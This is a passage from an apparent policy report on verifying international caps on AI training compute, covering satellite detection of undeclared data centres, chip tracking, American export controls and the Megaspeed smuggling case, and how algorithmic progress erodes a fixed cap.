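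The largest test on real equipment used eight chips in one machine, whereas a training run the size of Grok 4's needs about 145,000 H100s. Training could be easier to detect at that scale, because the combined power swings of chips working in step grow in proportion to the number of chips, while unrelated fluctuations grow only with its square root. With 10,000 chips, the training signal would stand out about 100 times more clearly than with one. But a real data centre runs many kinds of work at once. Kimpson and colleagues simulated one large job running alongside eight smaller training and fine-tuning runs, but none of the four studies tested its detector on the mixed work of a real data centre.

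Governments could combine several methods. Three methods that each independently missed 30% of violations would together miss only 2.7%. A state planning to cheat would prepare for all of them, so the real figure would be higher. Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain possible to evade until researchers make substantial progress. Until then, they recommend staff interviews and whistleblower protections, which need little preparation. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

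The experiments therefore give good reason to think that inspectors could catch a company that trained openly on chips it had declared for inference, but they do not show that inspectors could catch a determined government. Harack and colleagues estimate that governments would need five years of serious work before they could verify such rules. That looks reasonable, since the electrical tests have so far used a handful of chips and the sealed enclosures are still designs. Today, a government could count a rival's chips and watch it switch some off, but it could not be sure what the remaining chips were running.

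## Detection studies: finding data centres that nobody declared

Inspectors can check a data centre only if they know it exists. A government planning to exceed a cap could leave some of its chips undeclared, and the other parties would then have to find them among ordinary commercial buildings across the whole country. Open research suggests that satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents if nobody has tried to hide it, but smaller sites look much like other businesses.

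### Three tasks for an enforcer

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any chips capable of breaking an agreement must be supervised. The enforcer has to keep supervised chips within the rules, track new chips into supervised sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. They sorted the measures in eight proposals by task and found that most deal with chips already under supervision. Six of the eight proposals include satellite surveillance. By their count, Aguirre's plan and the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues include no measures for finding hidden sites. None of the eight proposals assesses how small a site its measures could detect.

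As the permitted amount of compute falls, supervising known chips becomes more expensive but not much harder in principle, because inspectors can monitor each chip and, as a last resort, cut a building's power. Tracking new chips also remains feasible. A secret factory might one day make simpler chips, but it would be larger and easier to find than the clusters it supplied. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to fail first, because it gets harder with every reduction.

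That ranking holds only if shutdown is an acceptable fallback. A cap meant to keep commercial services running has partly failed if inspectors have to switch the chips off. For such a cap, the unsolved problem of telling what declared chips are running could be as limiting as the search for undeclared ones.

### How size affects detection

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large cluster needs conspicuous cooling equipment. The table lists Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for power, cooling and similar sites, and adds the time each cluster would need for a forbidden run at 40% of peak speed. The power figure for 100,000 H100-equivalents is scaled up from their figure for 10,000.

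| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Similar sites | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling plant | Some of the 335–1,325 data centres above 10 MW | 7 hours | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 data centres above 10 MW | 2.9 days | 7.9 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Roughly 1,325–30,000 data centres | 29 days | 79 years |
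| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 data centres and millions of other businesses | 289 days | 790 years |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the kind of chillers also found at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre container and uses cooling units like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

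Electricity records have a similar limit. A power company would notice a steady demand of 10 MW but could not tell from the amount alone what the customer was using it for. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run day and night, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 MW.

Satellites could therefore help enforce a cap of 10^27 FLOP, because a single site too small for them to detect would need years to reach it. They would be of little use in enforcing the cap of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, because a cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month.

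As chips improve, a site can also hold more computing power without using more electricity. Scher and Thiergart cite computing per watt improving by about 1.6 times a year. If that continued, a 10 MW site equipped three years later would have about four times the computing power and give off no more heat. Each year of delay before an agreement would therefore mean more computing power in sites near the limit of detection.

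### The commercial background

The table's data-centre counts come from a 2023 survey by Pilz and Heim, who warned that it probably missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. Most data centres do no AI work. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that AI accounted for less than 20% of data-centre power use. An inspector who found a data centre missing from a treaty's list would therefore usually be looking at a lawful operation, such as a bank's computers or a web host's servers.

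Suppose a country had 1,000 large data centres outside the treaty and one of them was training a forbidden model. If analysts could clear 95% of the lawful ones without entering them, they would still have about 50 lawful sites on their list. Inspecting any of these could expose trade secrets, and some might run a government's classified networks.

Commercial secrecy also makes an illegal project less conspicuous. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes a landowner, Grosser, who was asked to sign a non-disclosure agreement in exchange for limited information about a project whose developer wanted his farm. The contract did not name the company behind the project. Developers have ordinary reasons for such secrecy, including land prices and competition, so an anonymous buyer and a silent local government are weak evidence that anyone is breaking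 a treaty.

### What satellites have found so far

The 10 MW limit rests largely on one piece of open research, a computer program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. At least one of those four was a small university cluster.

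The sample evidently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites the sample contained. If there were 30 and the program found them all, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%. They also give no false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal in a national search. A program that wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false leads for every million buildings.

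A more basic weakness is that any such sample includes only data centres somebody has already found, so it cannot show how well the program would find one that a government was hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. Intelligence agencies may do better than open researchers because they have sharper images and sources they don't disclose.

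Epoch AI has tried the harder task of finding sites across whole regions. According to its *Methodology*, researchers start from news reports, company statements and earlier databases, then search satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. While looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. In Mississippi, they recognised Amazon's buildings by comparing them with a site they already knew in Indiana.

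Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI's survey, *Data centers*, had located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put the survey's coverage at 46% of global AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. *Data centers* covers 96 sites with a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts for computing equipment, an average of about 157 megawatts each.

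The other half of the world's capacity is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI has concentrated on large American sites that opened in 2024 or later, and its coverage rose quickly as it worked. But it warns that it may have missed many sites below 100 MW, a threshold ten times Clymer's. Clymer tested whether a program could recognise a data centre in an image. But Epoch AI's researchers first have to work out where to look, usually with help from permits and press reports that a secret project would not generate.

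Outsiders can estimate a data centre's size fairly well once they have found it. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates of power capacity should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In one case, though, Epoch AI misread the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building. It also often cannot tell which company is using a data centre, let alone whether that company is training a model.

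### Chips without a known owner

Sales records give a different kind of evidence, because a hidden cluster cannot contain more chips than are missing from the accounts. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to build this argument:

- The world has about 20.2 million chips, very likely counted in H100-equivalents.
- Epoch AI can trace 15.7 million of them to a particular company.
- Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

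Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They use that figure as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The bound of one million missing H100-equivalents is too high to protect a cap. Running at 40% of peak, that many chips could reach 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. One secret owner is very unlikely to hold them all, since they probably belong to many ordinary firms. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says there is no definitive breakdown of these smaller owners. But a violator would need only a tenth of the missing chips to finish the same run in 289 days.

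Knowing who owns chips also does not show where they are. Epoch AI tracks who owns the chips, not who uses them, and a government could quietly take over part of a known company's stock. One per cent of the 15.7 million traced chips is 157,000, slightly more than a training run the size of Grok 4's would need. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025.

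### Following the chips instead of the buildings

Because buildings are an unreliable guide, Scher and Thiergart would put most effort into tracking chips from the factory onwards. In their example, a forbidden run on 100,000 H100s is split among 20 data centres, each with 5,000 chips and drawing about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each of these sites, and that even a 30% increase in the cost of the run would not deter it.

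Dividing the chips also gives investigators more sites to find. If each of the 20 sites independently had a 10% chance of discovery during the run, investigators would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. That chance would be lower if the same precautions protected all the sites.

Tracking chips also has commercial advantages. Inspectors could ignore the large majority of data centres, which contain no AI chips, and would need to watch fewer than 20 chip factories. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that governments could also compare customs and bank records with declared sites. A region would deserve investigation if it had imported far more AI chips than its declared data centres could hold.

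These methods work best on chips that companies have not yet sold. For chips already sold, investigators would have to reconstruct years of sales and resales, which no treaty required the owners to record.

### Informers and intelligence

A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, engineers and researchers, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, partly because they can reveal what chips are doing as well as where they are. Wasil and colleagues cite the American financial regulator, the SEC, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle a case over its misuse of customers' money, and three people who had exposed it later received $83 million between them.

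A person who exposed a state's secret AI project might face prison or worse, whereas the SEC protects informants under American law. The state could also stop its staff from contacting inspectors. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, which the suspected government would have to agree to.

Informers, like satellites, are less likely to reveal small sites. If each insider had a 0.2% chance of reporting a project in a given year, a project with 500 insiders would have a 63% chance of being exposed that year, and one with 50 would have a less than 10% chance.

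Intelligence agencies could also intercept communications or place sensors near a suspected building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, ground sensors can help confirm a suspicion but are no use for searching a whole country, because agencies must already know where to put them. Evidence from independent sources is more useful in combination. For example, a building that looks ordinary from above may have an unusually high electricity bill, and an engineer's tip can tell analysts which of 1,000 similar buildings to examine.

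### How much a state could hide, and for how long

The most detailed recent estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. Under the proposal, called Plan A, the United States and China would move nearly all their AI chips to licensed data centres that both countries could audit.

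The group estimated how many chips China could divert before the United States had unambiguous evidence, assuming that China began a year before the agreement and the United States enforced the plan competently. A passage quoted in the discussion below *Additional research for Plan A* gives an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The median should be below the top of the range, so the group must be assuming a future world stock of more than 100 million H100-equivalents, over three times the mid-2026 stock. The same percentages of the mid-2026 stock would be about 31,000 to 434,000 H100-equivalents. The group says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains very uncertain.

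*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the project, states the result more confidently, claiming that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips because most are in enormous data centres and sellers' records would lead to the rest. Rodriguez and Cox likewise report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. Both sources describe the same group's plan, so they add no independent support. Their figures are much higher than the 78% of chips that Epoch AI could trace to a company, mainly because the group assumes that both governments would open the sellers' records and cooperate. Such cooperation is plausible after a deal, but it would not help a government decide beforehand whether a deal was safe to sign.

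According to the essay, a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is an estimate of how long the project would take, not how long it could stay secret. It also depends on Plan A, under which declared developers in both countries would keep training better models with far more compute, so the hidden project would struggle to catch up. Under a fixed cap, declared developers would have to stop at the cap, and a hidden project could overtake them in training compute with a single run.

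A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 67 days with 434,000 H100-equivalents and about two and a half years with 31,000. Nobody knows the chance of discovery, but if it were 20% a year, the larger project would have a 96% chance of finishing its run unnoticed and the smaller one a 57% chance, not counting preparation time. A project that had to stay hidden for ten years would have an 11% chance of doing so.

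## Enforcement in practice: the controls on AI chips since 2022

American export controls are the only large trial of limiting AI compute so far. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips from Chinese companies while selling them to much of the rest of the world. Unlike a mutual cap, these controls do not have China's agreement, so China gives American inspectors only limited access and has little reason to look for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that selling smuggled chips is not illegal in China.

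The controls also leave American companies free to train models of any size, so they don't show whether a government would restrain its own industry. They do show how well chip sellers, cloud companies and a licensing agency can keep track of a product that commercial buyers want in huge numbers, and a cap would depend on much the same tracking.

### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues the licences.

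| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips above limits on both computing performance and link speed | Nvidia sold China about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s with slower links |
| October 2023 | A stricter test of computing performance; licences for 43 countries | Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million H20s |
| January 2025 | The "diffusion rule", with limits for most countries | BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule |
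| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Washington relented in July, but China then restricted imports |
| December 2025 | Approval of H200 sales to China | Orders started slowly |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 |

The sales figures are estimates from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Nvidia got the H800 under the 2022 limits by slowing the links between chips while leaving their arithmetic speed almost unchanged. The H800 is therefore a rough test of whether slow links prevent large training runs. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, using three times the compute that Scher and colleagues would allow. To prevent such runs, a treaty would need much slower links than the H800's.

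Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that in October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density (computing performance relative to chip size). Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic performance but fast memory. According to ChinaTalk, it may be better than an H100 at running models for customers. A chip that is good at this and weak at training is close to what supporters of a compute cap would want for commercial use, but the number of H20s partly made up for each chip's weakness. The 1.5 million H20s amount to about 224,000 H100-equivalents. Together, at 40% of their peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 129 days.

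The diffusion rule came closest to a worldwide limit on AI compute. It would have allowed unlimited exports to 18 allies and almost none to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Each other country would have had a default allowance of 790 million units of "total processing performance", according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That equals about 50,000 H100s. BIS abandoned the rule amid protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As a result, nobody knows how well national quotas would have worked.

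President Trump's approval of H200 sales reversed the earlier policy, since the H200 matches the H100's arithmetic performance and has more memory. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies could not order the chips until several months later, and then only for specific institutions and uses.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

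Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could usually rent them abroad. BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Data centres in South-East Asia grew quickly to meet the demand.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later. It requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will give Chinese companies a "significant volume" of computing. The same applies to companies based in Macau, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule covers both training and inference, so BIS does not have to tell the two apart.

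The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). For a single chip:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying that figure by the bit length gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The result is the same for 16-bit operations, because the chip performs half as many a second. Multiplying by bit length therefore removes the ambiguity about number formats in the draft treaties, at least for chips whose speed halves when the numbers double in length.

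National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the threshold at 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would take 38 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 105 years to reach 10^27. The rule would therefore catch any realistic attempt to rent enough chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP, but a run of 10^24 could stay below the threshold.

The threshold also counts access across "linked data centres" that share their work, so it avoids the main weakness of the Cold War computer controls, which applied to each machine separately. However, the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) notes that the threshold's wording does not settle whether it applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. The difference could be large at a site with dozens of Chinese tenants.

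Chip suppliers must obtain the data centre's own records on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The rules also cover indirect access, such as when a company outside China trains a model for a Chinese one. The duties continue after the sale. An operator that starts renting chips to Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence, even if someone else imported the chips.

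Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case and has not said what would count in an applicant's favour.

Nearly all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a higher risk of resale there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports.

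No licence is needed for computing that a Chinese company uses only for recommendation systems, which rank, filter or suggest products and content on services such as online shops and video apps. These systems must not generate new text, images or software. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), anyone relying on this exemption must report the customer, the amount of computing and the checks performed.

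The exemption creates the same problem as a compute cap, because BIS has to know what the chips are used for and not just who rents them. The largest rented sites are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, where DayOne operates two of them. ChinaTalk reports that 69% of DayOne's revenue comes from a single company with a leading short-video platform, which it says is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Such a company genuinely needs recommendation systems and also trains frontier models. BIS receives a written report, but the rule's published summary describes no technical way to check it.

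The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because the chips in them are not exported. A Chinese company could therefore still rent AI chips in Virginia that it is no longer allowed to rent in Malaysia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this gap.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The House of Representatives passed such a bill but the Senate did not, and BIS went ahead without it. BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

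### How much compute China obtained

ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate adds up every route by which Chinese companies could obtain advanced chips or the use of them:

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
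| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figures for legal imports and Chinese-made chips are based on company reports and are the most reliable. For rented compute, ChinaTalk assigned a plausible range to each known project, added an allowance for undiscovered ones and ran a simulation. A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models. It also arrived at about 2.8 million, though its author warned that both methods could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

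By the median figures, smuggled and rented chips supplied just over half of China's compute. Only the smuggling was clearly illegal at the time.

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The first of its two methods starts with chips that disappeared from lawful supply chains. Indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, and two cases account for nine-tenths of them. Epoch AI then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of the total had been discovered. This method gave a median estimate of 530,000.

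The other calculation starts with the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the amount each one handled, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own supplies. The result was 700,000. Epoch AI's final figure is a weighted combination of the results from the two methods.

The weakest part of the estimate is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and used a range of 10% to 80%. Its result is close to ChinaTalk's and an earlier one from CNAS, but the three are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI's market calculation follows the CNAS method. A single new case can also change an estimate considerably. When American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, ChinaTalk's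 median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

ChinaTalk built a new model in November 2026 to judge the rule on rented computing. In the model, rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute, down from more than a third in April. The amount of rented compute appears to have grown and the method also changed, so the lower share does not mean that Chinese companies were renting less. Among clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which ChinaTalk treats as usable for frontier training, the rented share is a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk describes its numbers as illustrative.

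The model also estimates that for every tenth of the rented compute the rule stops, China's frontier compute would be a little over a month behind where it would otherwise have been by the end of 2028. Stopping half would cause a delay of five or six months. About half the uncertainty in the model comes from not knowing how much rented compute the rule will stop, which depends on how many licences BIS grants and how broadly it reads the exemption for recommendation systems.

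Rented compute should be easier to police than smuggled chips because it is concentrated in a few very large sites. By ChinaTalk's count, three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. That count may miss smaller rented clusters because small data centres are hard to find.

### The Megaspeed investigation

One of the two largest smuggling allegations concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the other 50,000 went to China, they would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's model also includes the possibility that none did.

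Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers. It says inspections by Nvidia and by American and Malaysian authorities found no evidence of violations, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion. Megaspeed openly served Chinese customers from Malaysia, which was not in itself treated as a crime.

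The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to a government statement reported in The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. American agents and Singapore police visited Megaspeed, and the US Justice Department later took over the case as a criminal investigation. Singapore and Malaysia have their own inquiries.

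Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia said it had the Commerce Department's permission. The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe* relays a Bloomberg report that prosecutors have since sent Nvidia subpoenas about Megaspeed and Supermicro.

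More than two years after the investigation began, the public still does not know whether 50,000 chips are missing. A cluster with 111,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 260 days, so an investigation this slow could not protect a compute cap even if it eventually proved a violation. Inspectors with a treaty right to count the chips could settle the question much faster than the American investigators, who had to rely on a seller's records and other governments' cooperation.

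### Tracking chips with few inspectors

BIS has a few hundred employees to license and police every kind of controlled American product, and in 2025 it had one officer abroad covering South-East Asia. It expects the new rule to add only about 100 licence applications a year, but each could involve tens of thousands of chips and a long chain of owners and customers. ChinaTalk reports that BIS was already taking much longer to process licences than it had a few years earlier.

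Prosecutors have had some success. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* reports that the government says it has charged 17 people in six investigations into semiconductor smuggling worth billions of dollars. These cases may deter others, but they usually come after the chips have been smuggled out.

Chips that reported their own location would reduce the need for inspectors. A trusted server would send a chip a message, which the chip would answer using a secret key stored inside it. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time taken limits how far away the chip can be:

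greatest possible distance = speed of light × time for the round trip ÷ 2

If a chip responded to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it would have to be within 1,500 kilometres of that server, so it could be in Malaysia but not in mainland China. A chip that stopped responding might be broken, switched off or stolen, and an inspector would have to find out which.

In November 2026, US senators were considering a proposal to have the Commerce Department track AI chips. If BIS could already have located Megaspeed's chips this way, it might have resolved the dispute over the 50,000 in days. Under a compute cap, tracking would help inspectors find chips missing from declared data centres. It would not help with rented chips, because those are where their owners say they are. A law that covered only new sales would also miss the many chips already sold.

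### How sellers influenced the controls

Nvidia twice designed chips to fit just inside the limits. This was legal, and any company in its position might have done the same. BIS took a year to close the first gap and 18 months to restrict the second chip, the H20. The industry also helped end the diffusion rule before it took effect.

Officials have reportedly disagreed about how much pressure to put on the sellers. WilmerHale notes that BIS described its November rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own rule. According to The Korea Times, Trump acknowledged tension between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over Megaspeed and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to avoid damaging relations with China.

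More seriously, the New York Times has alleged, according to Hindustan Times, that Lutnick tried to weaken the limits on access to AI chips, and that a client of the financial firm he used to lead will operate a Malaysian data centre expected to serve a Chinese technology company. The Commerce and Justice departments have jointly praised Commerce's work on the Megaspeed case. The New York Times also reported, according to NDTV Profit, that Nvidia's chief lawyer asked Commerce investigators for information about that case in August 2025 and that they refused to meet him. These reported events do not establish that Nvidia received favourable treatment.

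The government has also turned down very large sales. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. ChinaTalk calculates that the chips would have almost doubled the compute Chinese companies had abroad.

The timing of the November rule suggests that scandal can outweigh commercial pressure for a while. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Hindustan Times that the affair had made several government departments more willing to act. A week after the rule, ChinaTalk reported that Trump had successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang. ChinaTalk now doubts that the Commerce Department will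 enforce the rule.

### Whether the controls have worked

The best evidence in favour of the controls is how little compute China has. It has an estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled and rented chips, which is slightly fewer than OpenAI and Anthropic had between them at the end of 2025. China has the money, electricity and engineers to use far more.

Chinese factories have not made enough AI chips to replace those restricted by the controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that restrictions on chipmaking equipment, including ASML's lithography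 machines, also make production harder.

Some of the shortfall has other causes. China itself restricted H20 imports, partly to support its own chipmakers, after Washington had relented, and American companies have spent more on data centres than anyone else. No study cited here separates these effects from those of the controls.

Critics of the controls point to what Chinese companies have achieved despite them. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. China could not buy these chips legally, so if the analysis is right, the laboratories must have rented or smuggled them. Fedasiuk, citing the White House, says that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Blackwell servers in Thailand.

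Both sides can be right, because the controls only had to slow China down, whereas a cap has to prevent individual training runs. A run the size of Grok 4's would need only about 5% of China's estimated compute, so controls that denied China most of the chips it wanted could still leave enough for several such runs. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers alone supplied more than four times as many chips as one such run needs, though probably not to a single buyer.

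The controls have been most effective at the factory stage, where withholding memory and chipmaking machines has held back Chinese production for years. Even there, BIS relied on some foreign chipmakers' own assurances about the chips they made for Chinese designers until the November rule restricted this practice, and nobody has published a good estimate of how many of those chips evaded the controls. The larger leaks came after the sale, when enforcement depended on knowing who had a chip and who was using it. A compute cap that leaves companies free to buy chips would have to be enforced at that later stage, and inspectors would also have to establish what each customer was running.

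## Measurements: how fast a fixed cap loses its force

Even if inspectors could see every chip and training run, a compute cap would weaken over time as developers learned to do more with the compute it allowed. They could improve their methods and data, or let a finished model work longer on each problem. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over several sites, which makes a violation harder to detect.

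### How quickly better methods reduce the compute needed

Researchers measure this progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a model trained at the cap is as capable as one that would originally have needed:

cap × g^t

The best-known estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others. They fitted a statistical model to language models released between 2012 and 2023, separating the effect of larger models and datasets from improvement over time. They found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a factor of 2.7 a year, which most writers round to 3. The estimate covers the first large training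 run but not post-training. It also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI acknowledges in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this assumption is false, and that correcting it could make the estimated growth in efficiency as much as nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

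capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. This result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models in three families. One family gives a factor of 4 a year and another gives 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

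MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. Its author, Aaron Scher, who also helped write MIRI's draft treaty, tracked the least training compute any model had needed to reach each of a series of capability levels between 2023 and 2025. The median drop across the levels was a factor of 16 per year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was a factor of about 60.

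The rates for individual levels ran from 2 to 30,000 times a year. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that two models with unusually wasteful training had inflated the result. Scher left both out and still got a median of 16 and an average of 44, and the critic withdrew that point. Other objections stand. Newer models may do well partly because developers train them for popular benchmarks, or because test questions have leaked into their training data. After considering other evidence, Scher estimates 20 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

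The last column below shows how long it would be before a model as capable as Grok 4 could be trained within a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4 was trained with 500 times that much compute.

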